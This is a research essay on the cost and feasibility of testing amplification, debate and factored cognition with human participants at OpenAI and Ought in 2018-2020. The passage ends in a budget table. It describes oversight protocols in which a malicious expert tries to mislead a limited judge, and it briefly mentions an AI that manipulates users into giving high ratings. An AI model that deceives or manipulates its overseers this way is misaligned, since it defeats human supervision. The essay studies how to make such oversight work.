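# The cost and feasibility of testing decomposition-based oversight with people in place of AI

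## Why people were used in place of AI systems

Decomposition-based oversight is a family of proposals for supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. The supervisor splits the task, or the checking of the system's answer, into pieces small enough for a weaker judge to handle. The two versions that matter most here date from 2018, when no AI system could yet do what the proposals required of it. So between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI, the AI laboratory that later released ChatGPT, and Ought, a small American research non-profit, tested the proposals with people in every role, including those meant for AI. An experiment of this kind is a human-only testbed.

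### The supervision problem

To train a machine learning system, developers need a signal that marks each output as better or worse. In Go, a program can compute this signal from the final score. In photo sorting, a person can look at each picture and label it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks, or understand enough of the work to judge someone else's attempt.

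The obvious workarounds are poor. If a city trained a system on how its transit designs turn out, Christiano and colleagues point out, each new data point would arrive after a ten-year delay. A capable system trained on something quicker to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher then working at OpenAI, gave a more concrete example in a 2018 talk in London. She said that she could not tell whether a large set of industrial robots was doing a good job overall, but that a person could check whether one small action by one robot would have one small result. The schemes try to use small checks like this to reach the overall judgement.

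### Amplification and debate

Amplification makes a stronger question-answerer out of many copies of a weaker one. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a person H receives a question, writes sub-questions, passes each to a copy of a model X, reads what comes back and composes an answer. H and the copies together form a composite, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, which should answer a little better than X alone. The researchers then train X to predict the composite's answers, and the improved X serves as H's assistant in the next round. At the start X answers at random and H is in effect working alone. Later H mostly coordinates. One of their examples, slightly shortened, splits like this:

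- Which of two designs for a public transit system is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which groups of riders does each design serve badly?
    - How often will each be out of service?
  - Which costs less in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build, and how does this one differ?
  - What could go wrong with each?

A question tree consists of a top question, its sub-questions, their sub-questions, and so on. The person who looks up the cost of comparable projects does not need to know anything about riders, and the person who answers the top question does not need to see the construction accounts.

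Ought studied decomposition with human participants under the name factored cognition, which means solving a complex thinking task through small sub-tasks, each done by someone with little context. Its president, Andreas Stuhlmüller, noted that researchers could train models only where they had clear metrics or easy feedback, and therefore proposed to make progress on open-ended questions by studying how people tackle them. Participants at first produced answers through sub-tasks (factored generation). From March 2019, they checked answers that experts had produced (factored evaluation).

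A thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to the project, illustrates both the idea and its cost. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. This is cheap with software copies. With people, a single question that used the whole allowance would take about 25 participant-hours (hours of one participant's work) at one level of delegation and about 2,500 at two. Nobody would need the full allowance for every question, but the maximum grows about a hundredfold with each added level.

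Debate needs far less work per question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained only to win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The full reason for the answer is a huge tree of arguments, but the judge follows only one path through it and hears nothing about beaches, prices or flight times. Irving and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a strong debater would have raised any of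 those points if it had been decisive.

The argument in "AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The paper supports the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can do only quick computations and checks a single answer unaided can settle the problems in NP, the class whose solutions can be checked quickly. The same judge, watching a perfectly played debate, can settle the problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The judge in the proof never makes a mistake, so the result does not show whether the claim holds for human judges.

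### An untested assumption about people

Human judges make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They also imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. Such a judge can reach the right verdict in theory, but they expected real people to do worse, and they called the matter an empirical question.

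Amplification relies on people in a similar way. Its key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. They expected this partly because the team need not be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, training can build on the gain. The copies can also work one after another, and nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. Human organisations have those problems and still outperform individuals in many fields.

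The success of organisations is weak evidence that people with limited context can reach right answers together, as amplification and debate both require. Colleagues in a firm share years of background and can ask each other what a request meant. A worker deep in a question tree has a context limit, which caps the time they may spend or the text they may read, and may see only one sub-question.

Neither 2018 paper tested the assumption. Christiano and colleagues ran amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person to split up the problems. They wrote that this shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The algorithm made between 6,000 and 24,000 decomposition decisions per problem. At a minute per decision, a person would have needed 100 to 400 hours for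 each problem, even though these problems had known and tidy decompositions.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to an image classifier that acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of debates. The result is encouraging for the debate game, but software had again taken the place of the fallible human judge.

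### The case for all-human experiments

In February 2019, Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that experiments keep the human participants and replace the AI systems with people too.

Irving and Askell start from the plan of teaching AI systems what people want by asking people many questions. The result can be only as good as the answers, which suffer from people's biases, gaps in knowledge and limited time to think. Debate is meant to help by giving the judge reasons. It helps if the judge is willing to drop a bias once somebody points it out, but it could make things worse if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed and rewards the debater who confirms it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate corrects a judge's faults above some threshold of ability and magnifies them below it. They called this an intuition and did not know whether people are above the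 threshold.

Only experiments could settle that, and they needed debaters. Real debates in natural language were well beyond the AI systems of the day, so tests with machines had to stay with toy tasks, where the trouble might never appear. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short notice published alongside the paper, warns that machine learning might be too weak to uncover a flaw that shows up only when people discuss a complicated question about values. But the uncertainty was about the judge, who was already human, so two people could play the debaters. This is a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" study from research on human-computer interaction, in which a person secretly does the work of a machine, except that here the participants know. Asked after her London talk whether this meant faking the AI, Askell said yes and added that much of the work could happen before the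 relevant capabilities existed.

The logic is sound but limited. The hard part is running an experiment that answers the right question, and Irving and Askell spend much of their paper on this problem.

Irving and Askell list nine requirements for a good task. The experimenter must know the true answer, though the scheme is meant for questions where nobody does. The false answer must be plausible, or the honest debater will win just because the lie is obvious. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check some facts. Neither side should be able to write out a complete proof within the debate. The liar's voice or timing should not give them away. There must also be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical analysis. These requirements conflict. Someone who knows physics well enough to debate it may be a bad liar, and it is hard to find many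 people who can do both. Irving and Askell suggest paying for such people, noting that machine learning is a well-funded field, or broadening the definition of expertise to include hobbies such as cricket.

Training debaters adds to the cost. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the *winning* strategy, and a test with unpractised debaters cannot show that, because a better liar might have won. Experimenters therefore have to train debaters before measuring judges, and may have to do so again whenever the task changes. Judges may need training too. Irving and Askell's model for this was the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of forecasting, which found that some amateurs reliably out-predicted professionals and that brief training in probability still helped a year or more later. They hoped for similarly skilled "superjudges", but would first have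 to find out how good untrained people are, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether groups judge better than individuals. For the eventual training of an advanced AI system, as opposed to these experiments, they could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people.

The researchers worried most about a false pass, in which the scheme works with people but then fails with AI systems. A person who dislikes lying, or has had little practice at it, makes it easy for the honest side to win. They therefore thought a failure with people would be more believable than a success, and useful to find early.

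Irving and Askell's own pilots suggest that failures can also mislead. In one, two experts debated whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal, and the layperson judging the debate picked the liar. The judge had misread the question, and the honest expert never noticed because the judge had no way to speak up. In the next debate, on how fast a quantum computer can solve a standard logic problem, judges could ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest expert. The improvement may have come from the new rule or the new topic. Two debates are too few to tell which, and Irving and Askell did not offer the transcripts as data.

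The pilots also gave an early indication of how much time such tests take. For the quantum debate, Irving and Askell capped the text at 3,000 words and asked later readers to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes judging it. When the judge asked both experts for the result of a calculation, the judge was told that this would need an adjournment, so the debate continued without it. An earlier debate, in which the debaters could take back moves, had lasted many hours. In the least demanding pilot, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest side usually won. But a judge could undermine the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name details of the picture, because people are slow to invent details, which might not be true of a machine.

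An October 2019 update from Ought gives one measure of how well language models could do this work. Its researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to break a question into sub-questions, look each one up on Google and combine the answers. The system got about 30% right on Complex Web Questions, a collection of puzzles such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools has the latest founding date. That figure depends on the searching as well as the splitting, so it doesn't measure the model alone, but these puzzles take only a few look-ups each and are much simpler than comparing transit systems. Ought concluded that machine learning could not yet do open-ended reasoning and continued to experiment mainly with people. Language models took over the participants' roles later.

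### What to count

The number of people per trial, hours worked per trial, elapsed time and number of finished trials show how much labor and time the human-only testbeds took and what they could prove. A trial is one top-level question carried through to a final answer that can be scored. Elapsed time can be much longer than the hours worked, because a worker who sends off a sub-question must wait until somebody picks it up. A tree of sub-questions that takes few participant-hours can therefore stay open for weeks.

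An experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, depends on the number of finished trials. Suppose a judge choosing between two answers would be right 75% of the time under some scheme, against 50% for guessing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 30 finished, independent trials. If the judge would be right only 60% of the time, the experimenter needs about 200. Each trial in Ought's thought experiment with one level of delegation takes 25 participant-hours. At that rate, testing one version of one scheme would take about 750 hours in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

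## Volunteer sessions in 2018: short time limits and few solved problems

Ought ran its first group experiments in the second half of 2018, with unpaid volunteers and two programs, Mosaic and Relay. In Mosaic, participants worked on pieces of a question tree. In Relay, they took turns working on a single programming problem, with ten minutes each. The experiments took about 97 participant-hours in total, roughly the labour of four trials in the thought experiment with one level of delegation. Participants solved four problems in Relay and only a few in Mosaic.

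Ought called this work exploratory. It wanted to learn how to run such experiments and did not expect substantial evidence for or against factored cognition for at least another few months. The sessions do give a first idea of how much labour decomposition takes when people do all of it.

### From one user to several

By July 2018, Ought had tried Mosaic only informally, with one user at a time. A user who writes a sub-question and then answers it still remembers what it was for, so these tests left out the main difficulty, which is working without that context. A group test, in which each participant sees only their own piece, would be a cheap way to find out how much harder this makes the work. Ought thought it should already have run one. Mosaic could not yet assign work to several people, so Ought planned to have a human manager distribute tasks to about five participants.

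The manager's job was harder than Ought had expected. A manager has to keep two people from working on the same piece at once, spread the effort evenly over the top-level questions, and make sure that sub-questions have answers before anyone returns to the question above them. In the sessions that followed, 7 to 10 participants generally worked for 90 seconds at a time, so a manager would have had to make a new assignment every 9 to 13 seconds while keeping track of several trees. Zak Miller, a contract web developer, added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic, which let the group sessions go ahead.

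### Mosaic: reading questions in 90-second pieces

Over about two months, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment) and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 participant-hours, including some time spent discussing strategy.

In six of the seven sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, which are easy to score because they have known answers. Participants saw one workspace at a time. Each workspace was a page with a single question or sub-question and any text the person above had passed down. Participants could answer the question or write sub-questions for others. The 90 seconds came out of the workspace's time budget, and participants could pass some of that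 budget on to the sub-questions they wrote. In the second session, the group worked on five SAT questions this way and produced five trees.

The participants finished few of the questions they started. The sessions lasted only an hour, and according to Ought, questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took "at least 1-2 hours" with factored cognition. The minimum overhead is therefore between 6 times (one hour against ten minutes) and 24 times (two hours against five minutes), or 12 times if the 5-minute questions took one hour and the 10-minute questions took two.

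Ought does not make clear whether the one to two hours are elapsed time or the total labour of everyone who worked on the question. Ought blames the one-hour sessions for the unfinished questions, which suggests elapsed time. But a session with 7 to 10 people and five questions provides only 1.4 to 2 participant-hours per question, even if nobody stops to discuss anything, so a shortage of total labour would explain the unfinished questions equally well. The estimated overhead depends on which reading is right. If a group spread over five questions needs one to two hours of elapsed time, each question takes 1.4 to 4 participant-hours and the overhead is about 8 to 48 times.

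Either way, the ratio is a rough estimate. It does not come from comparing people who answered the questions alone with others who answered the same questions in pieces, and the participants were still learning the method. Ought felt confident that they could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to test it.

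### Relay: ten minutes each on a programming problem

Participants in Mosaic had to work in a tree. Ought dropped that requirement in Relay to see which strategies people would invent for themselves. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, had suggested the game. Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the experiments from September to November 2018.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. Then a new player took over the notes and code. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

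Ought counted 98 users, who made 281 attempts, each one player's ten-minute turn. They spent about 47 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they tried. Goldhaber later gave slightly higher figures of 103 programmers and 48 hours.

Solving four of 40 problems is weak evidence against decomposition, because each problem got only about 70 minutes of work on average (47 hours in total). One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the average chain received about as much labour as one person would need without interruptions. Shlegeris had guessed that ten-minute turns would less than double the work for some easily divided programming jobs, such as building the visible part of a web application. Even a doubling would have raised the requirement to between 40 minutes and three hours. Mosaic's overhead of 6 to 24 times would have raised it to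 between 2 and 36 hours, although a ratio measured on reading questions may not apply to programming.

The labour was also uneven. The longest chain had 41 players and used nearly seven hours, which leaves an average of about an hour for each of the other 39 problems. Fifteen problems had at most four turns, or 40 minutes of work. Volunteers stopped adding to most chains before there had been enough work to test whether decomposition works, so those abandoned chains don't show that it failed.

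Some chains are more informative than the total. On the problem Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and had the correct answer after three turns. On A Scoop of Blancmange, players took 13 turns to reach an answer that was wrong by one in the eighth decimal place. The problem counts as unsolved, though the players had probably found a nearly correct method.

The 41-player chain worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about counting numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program kept a row of yes-or-no flags to record which digits a number had used so far. One line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to "no". The group made substantial progress on the rest of the problem, but the bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably kept them from the right answer. By then the code was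 long and complicated, and ten minutes was too short to both understand it and find the faulty line.

This is good evidence that errors can go uncaught in a long chain where nobody has time to check all of the work. It is weaker evidence against decomposition itself, because a player could have spent a turn writing a test for that part of the program. Ought listed tests and checks for sub-problems among the strategies that seemed to help.

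### Reading time and limits on text

A Relay player had to read the problem, the notes and the code before adding anything. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading such a document took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

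A little arithmetic shows how quickly reading can use up a time limit. Suppose a problem needs $W$ minutes of productive work, each turn lasts $T$ minutes, and the player spends the first $r$ minutes reading. The chain then needs

$$\frac{W}{T-r}\ \text{players and}\ \frac{WT}{T-r}\ \text{minutes of labour.}$$

If a problem takes an hour of productive work and each turn lasts ten minutes, a chain needs 12 players and two hours of labour when each player spends five minutes reading, and 30 players and five hours when each spends eight. If reading takes all ten minutes, the chain never finishes. The formula treats reading time as fixed, but in practice it tends to grow as notes accumulate, so a chain can slow down as it gets longer.

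Relay players kept the reading short by using brackets and strikethrough to show later players what to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying the notes and writing out next steps, which did not directly advance the solution. Ought also saw some benefit when players planned the next person's turn, or kept a list that separated tasks ready to start from those still too vague. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

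Mosaic had a much tighter limit of 90 seconds. This forced people to divide the work, but Ought concluded that the frantic pace might make questions harder than necessary. It came to prefer limits on text, for example allowing a workspace to take in and send out at most 400 characters, or about 70 words. Someone who sees only 70 words can't read a whole passage, so they still have to rely on other people's answers, but they can think for as long as they like.

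Amplification depends on whether people who each see little of a problem can solve it together, and text limits test this more directly than time limits do. When someone fails under a 90-second limit, an experimenter can't tell whether they had too little context or too little time. A text limit, however, doesn't cap the labour in each piece, so the cost of a trial is hard to predict. The last of the seven Mosaic sessions had no time limits, but one session was too few to show whether participants did better without them.

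### Oracles for uninformative branches

More time per question would have let the groups finish more trees, but they would have spent much of it on sub-questions that clearly split into easy steps, and the experimenters would have learned very little from that work. Ought therefore added what it called oracles to Mosaic. These participants have full background information and no budget limit, and they answer such sub-questions directly, so the ordinary participants can work on the branches where decomposition might fail.

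Oracles can save a lot of work, because an oracle's answer replaces a sub-question and all the further sub-questions beneath it. But a trial with oracles shows only that a group with limited context can solve certain parts of a question if the other parts are answered correctly. The experimenters also have to guess in advance which branches are uninformative, and a wrong guess could hide the step that would have failed. Because oracles skip part of the labour of decomposition, these trials are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the cost of a complete trial.

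### Newcomers, uneven skill and bugs

Even when people had put plenty of work into a Relay chain, its failure was hard to interpret. A good player makes a small contribution that leaves the next player in a better position, because trying to get as far as possible in ten minutes often leaves a mess. Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn this, but the 98 users took only 281 turns, an average of fewer than three each. A smaller group of regulars did much of the work, so many of the others must have left before they had learned to play well.

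Skill at the puzzles also varied widely, and Ought noted that some participants could not have solved them even working alone. A chain of such players might fail because of the ten-minute turns or because the problem was too hard for them in any format. Goldhaber did not run a rigorous comparison with similar players working alone on the same problems, which he would have needed to separate these causes. Players were also mostly strangers and could not be sure that earlier code was correct, and sometimes it wasn't. Ought responded by switching Relay to fixed teams.

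Mosaic had fewer of these problems. After early tests with its staff and friends, Ought decided it wanted a mostly stable group who could get better at decomposition and revise their strategies together. Ought had also asked participants in those tests to hold back in various ways, such as by leaving some of their time unused. It dropped these restrictions and let people do whatever the software allowed.

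The participants still needed shared habits. Someone with time left in their branch's budget could use all of it or return it for use elsewhere, and the best choice depended on what everyone else was doing. The group wrote down proposed norms for such cases but never reached the point where everyone followed them consistently. So a slow Mosaic session may reflect poor coordination among beginners as much as any limit of decomposition.

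Goldhaber later thought that Relay had not been particularly informative about the larger question. Groups had found the puzzles difficult, and he could not tell whether this was because of the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else. If the groups had done well, he might have moved on to competitions between teams to develop better strategies. From watching the players, he concluded that software should let each player hide whatever the next one does not need, and that a strategy should start by deciding what each sub-task must return to the person who asked for it.

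Relay is a useful correction to Irving and Askell's expectation that a failure with people would be more believable than a success. A failure is believable only if the experiment has ruled out the ordinary reasons a group might not finish a puzzle. Ruling these out takes trained participants and a comparison group, both of which add hours.

### What the volunteers' hours could buy

Stuhlmüller described the Mosaic volunteers as people who knew the research background, including what amplification is and what problem it is meant to solve. Their knowledge made them good critics, and most of the improvements to Mosaic came from their suggestions. It also makes it hard to say whether people recruited from outside the field would have needed more or less time.

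Stuhlmüller defended keeping the sessions small. He thought researchers could easily do busywork without learning anything about the question of interest, so he wanted good feedback on the method before he collected data. The set-up changed a great deal from week to week, and he believed that scaling up any earlier version would have been a mistake. This is a reasonable way to develop an experiment, but because the seven sessions did not repeat the same test, adding up their results would not give a meaningful success rate.

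The questions were also easier than the ones that matter. Stuhlmüller later admitted to a "sleight of hand" in the examples from a talk on factored cognition, which split up fairly concrete problems such as rough numerical estimates. He wrote that for problems far beyond what the human supervisor could tackle alone, people would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seems harder to get right. SAT reading questions are closer to his concrete examples. Ought found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" on them, and suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard core of the problem.

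Neither programme paid its participants, so there is no wage cost per trial. The spending went on staff and contractors. The Future of Life Institute gave Ought a grant of $225,000 over two years for factored cognition, but Ought did not say how much of it went on these sessions. Miller spent six months overhauling Mosaic. If he worked close to full time, that was several times longer than participants in both programmes combined spent on the problems. In a related project, on using machine learning to predict people's considered judgements, Ought estimated that Stuhlmüller alone had put in about 400 hours for relatively little scientific gain. Participants' hours can therefore be a small part of the work an experiment requires. By the end of 2018, Ought had decided to hire somebody whose main job would be to run experiments.

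Volunteers cost little, but they worked in one-hour sessions or ten-minute turns, which were too short for the problems. Stuhlmüller planned to replace them with contractors, who could work longer and come back more often.

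## Paid contractors in 2019: wages, training and unfinished question trees

In March 2019, Ought began paying participants and switched them from building up answers to checking answers that experts had already written. By October, according to Ought, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, more than all the volunteer sessions of 2018 put together. Ought still could not show that the method worked, because question trees grew too large to finish and participants did not find good strategies by playing. Wages were a fairly small part of the problem.

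### Why Ought switched to checking answers

A participant in factored generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation picks the better of two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat".

The size of the trees was one reason for the change. After a few experiments, Ought realised that answering any interesting question took an extremely large tree. Oracles, the fully informed participants of 2018, could answer whole branches directly, but then somebody had to choose which branches the other participants should spend time on. An adversary who wins by finding a branch where decomposition fails would choose these branches well, and an experiment that combines such an adversary with experts who answer directly is already close to factored evaluation.

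Ought also saw no point in rebuilding an answer from small pieces if someone could already give a good one. When a machine learning system produces good answers by itself, its supervisor only has to recognise them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Ought's example was Sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes much less effort than filling one in. Sudoku is a more favourable example than most because fixed rules settle every dispute, whereas two people can read the same review and disagree about its tone.

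The remaining reason concerned training. Factored generation gives a model examples of good behaviour to copy. If the model copies them imperfectly, its developers need a separate measure of how far its behaviour is from the example to know how bad each departure is. A judge who compares two answers says directly which is better. The new trees also grew large, but this argument holds even if checking saves no labour.

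### A round with one judge and two experts

Ought used album reviews from Pitchfork, a music website. The judge had to work out what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters (about 115 words) of the review. Two experts could read all of it. The honest expert gave a good answer, and the malicious expert gave a wrong one meant to sound plausible. The judge did not know which expert was which and could ask them up to six questions before choosing.

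Suppose the honest expert answers that the reviewer is disappointed, and the malicious expert answers that the reviewer loves the album. The judge asks for the clearest sign of disappointment. The honest expert quotes a sentence that calls the songs tired. The malicious expert says there is no such sign, because the sentence is about the band's previous record. A second judge, not the first, decides between these two answers to the sub-question, and may also read 650 characters and ask six questions. If the experts' quotations make it obvious which record the sentence is about, the second judge chooses at once, and the winning answer goes back to the first judge.

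Neither expert could lie about the wording of a quotation or its place in the text, so in principle every dispute could be narrowed to a few words that a judge could read. The process ends only when judges choose without asking anything further. Each sub-question needs a different judge because somebody who followed the whole argument would learn much of the review, and the experiment would no longer test people with little context.

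The gap between judge and experts was artificial, because the judge could probably have answered the question in minutes if given the whole review. This made the results easy to score. But a person supervising an expert physicist lacks understanding as well as text, and quotations will not give them that understanding.

Ought wanted judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. In October 2019 it reported that it had not yet shown that they could, and it did not say how many question trees were finished or how often the honest answer won.

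### How quickly the trees grow

If every judge asks $b$ sub-questions and the tree has $d$ levels below the top question, the number of questions is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

A tree with six sub-questions per question and three levels below the top question has 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 questions. Each question needs a judge and two experts, so the tree takes at least 777 assignments, where an assignment is one participant's turn on one question. Ought did not publish the average length of an assignment, so the hours below assume 15 minutes. The wages assume $25 an hour, the rate Ought advertised.

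| Sub-questions per judge | Levels | Questions | Assignments | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 21 | 5 | $130 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 45 | 11 | $280 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 120 | 30 | $750 |
| 6 | 2 | 43 | 129 | 32 | $810 |
| 6 | 3 | 259 | 777 | 194 | $4,860 |

Each judge could ask at most six questions, and would ask fewer if they could decide sooner. With three levels of questions, asking three per judge instead of six cuts the work by more than five-sixths.

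Ought found that even skilled, well-trained participants sometimes misread a question or selected the wrong answer by accident. It did not want the malicious expert to win that way, so by October it was looking into ensembling, which means giving several people the same piece of work and combining their answers, in this case by vote. If each judge errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong $3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$ of the time. But putting three people on every assignment triples the labour, so the largest tree in the table needs 2,331 assignments and about $14,600 in wages.

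Even that assumes the three judges share one set of sub-questions. If each judge asks six of their own, every question has 18 branches and the tree has 6,175 questions. Voting also corrects only the mistakes that judges make independently. A convincing lie that fools one judge will probably fool the other two, and the experiment was supposed to measure how often judges believe convincing lies.

### Two months without an answer

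In one extreme case Ought described, a tree stayed open for more than two months without an answer to the top question. It had 42 sub-questions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Counting the top question, that is 43 questions, the same number as in a full tree with six sub-questions per judge and two levels below the top question, although the real tree may have had a different shape. Such a full tree needs at least 129 assignments, or 171 if every judge above the bottom level returns after each answer to ask the next question. The unfinished tree had already taken more assignments than either figure.

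If each of the 195 assignments took 15 minutes, the total was about 49 hours and $1,200 in wages. At five minutes each, they would have cost about $400, and at half an hour, about $2,400. None of these sums is large for a research organisation, but the work did not produce a single finished trial.

The 49 hours of work on this tree took two months. The players together worked three times that many hours in one week in October. If they worked at the same rate while this tree was open, they spent less than 4% of their hours on it. Almost all of the two months was therefore waiting, since the experiment was turn-based and people logged in when it suited them.

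A question tree takes much longer to finish if judges ask their questions one at a time instead of all at once. Suppose each hand-over takes a day. In a full two-level tree where judges ask all six questions at once, the branches run in parallel and the top judge can decide on the eighth day. If judges wait for each answer before asking the next question, the same tree takes 128 days. Ought did not say which its judges did, but asking everything at once makes follow-up questions less useful, because the judge has not yet read the earlier answers.

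The 22 participants averaged nearly nine assignments each on this one tree. Many probably saw several parts of the same argument, and so knew more about the review than someone with a single sub-question would. Strictly preventing this would have required far more people. The three-level tree in the table requires 259 judges who have each seen no other part of it, about four times the number of participants Ought had.

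### Following one branch

Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree to explore one path down the tree, and on every other branch one of them yields to the other's answer.

If each judge who asks questions asks six, the experts answer 19 questions on a three-level path, compared with 259 in a full tree, and only four judges make a choice. Even if both experts answer every question, the trial takes 42 assignments, counting one per judge, and about $260 in wages. Each further level adds 13 assignments to a path but makes a full tree about six times larger.

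The saving depends on how well the experts choose a path. The honest expert has to know which branch contains the decisive lie and whether judges will be able to recognize it there. If the wrong answer depends on small distortions in three branches, the honest expert can contest only one, and the other two may be enough to mislead the judge at the top. A full tree might have exposed all three. The malicious expert can also choose badly. If they yield on a branch where judges would have gone wrong, the honest expert wins and a flaw in the scheme stays hidden, which is the false pass that Irving and Askell feared. It is also unclear why two experts with opposite aims would agree on a path, and Ought did not explain what happened when they disagreed.

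Debate relies on the same assumption, because its judge also follows only one path. With Most Interesting Branch, Ought could finish trials, but the results would be evidence about full trees only if the contractors on both sides were strong players.

### Hiring players and waiting for strategies

Ought advertised for contractors to play judges, honest experts and malicious experts remotely, with flexible hours, at $25 an hour. It expected skill with language to matter more than skill in mathematics or engineering. It wanted people who could work 5 to 20 hours a week for at least a few months, because they would need time to become good at the work. The application took about 20 minutes, and those who passed this first stage would earn the full rate during training. Ought took the posting down for a while because it received more applications than it could manage.

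The contractors may have had too little practice. Divided among 60 people, 150 hours a week is two and a half hours each, half the minimum in the advertisement. The headcount and the hours are both lower bounds, and some people surely played much more than others, but a typical contractor was probably taking only a few turns a week. Ought thanked its participants for, among other things, the jokes they hid in their malicious answers. A judge who learned to spot these jokes could identify a malicious answer without weighing the argument.

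Ought had set up the experiments as a game, with rules and feedback, and expected strategies to emerge as more people tried to win. Some interesting tactics emerged, but many of the strategies were too specific to the rules of this game and the conventions of Pitchfork reviews to be useful elsewhere. A player trying to win a round about an album has no reason to look for a method that would also work on climate policy. Inventing good strategies was also hard, both for participants and for Ought's own staff. Ought had recruited participants for their skill with language, and they worked a few hours at a time. It came to think that a few people should instead work on strategies in long stretches, preferably people with a background in probability and logic.

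The strategies that people did write down give an idea of the difficulty:

- *Claim Validation*, by Erol Can Akbaba, splits each answer into separate claims. The experts provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- *Malicious Credences*, by Liam Donovan, has the experts state how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it might mislead. They then give the evidence that should most change the judge's mind.
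- Paul Christiano and William Saunders, who led Ought's machine learning projects, proposed that the judge always ask which procedure to use for deciding between the two answers, and then carry it out.
- *Factored Justification*, by Saunders, and a related idea by Mati Roy, who helped manage the contractors, require a complete argument for each answer, in a standard format, before any checking starts.

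Ought thought that none of these proposals was enough on its own. Under the one by Christiano and Saunders, for example, a malicious expert will recommend a procedure that favours the wrong answer, so somebody must first judge between two procedures. That adds a new question with two rival answers, and the tree gets deeper before anybody has looked at the review. Factored Justification avoids some of this by fixing the whole argument in advance, and Ought's argument-checking experiment of January 2020 worked in a similar way.

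By October Ought had decided that its employees would design the strategies and contractors would carry them out. It would start with single-layer trees and add layers only once those worked reliably. This was a better experiment because when a judge picks the wrong answer while following a fixed strategy in a small tree, the experimenter can see whether the judge departed from the strategy or the strategy itself failed. Single-layer trees are also cheap, at about $130 each even with the full six sub-questions. Ought had also set up a review board of ten academics to advise on experimental method. But by then it had less than three months left before it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019.

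### Wages and the rest of the budget

At the advertised rate of $25 an hour, 150 hours a week costs $3,750, or about $195,000 a year. This assumes that every participant earned that rate, that Ought paid for every hour, and that the October pace held for 52 weeks. The paid experiments did not last a full year, so Ought probably spent less.

Its tax filings allow a rough check. Ought's financial year ran from March 2019 to February 2020 and so covers the whole period of factored evaluation. It spent $1,183,867 in that year, according to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a collection of figures from the filings. Siviq, a website that republishes such filings in more detail, breaks the total down into the items from which this table is calculated:

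| Spending, March 2019 to February 2020 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and payroll taxes | $696,325 | 59% |
| Zak Miller, web developer | $160,100 | 14% |
| All other programme contractors, including participants | $161,824 | 14% |
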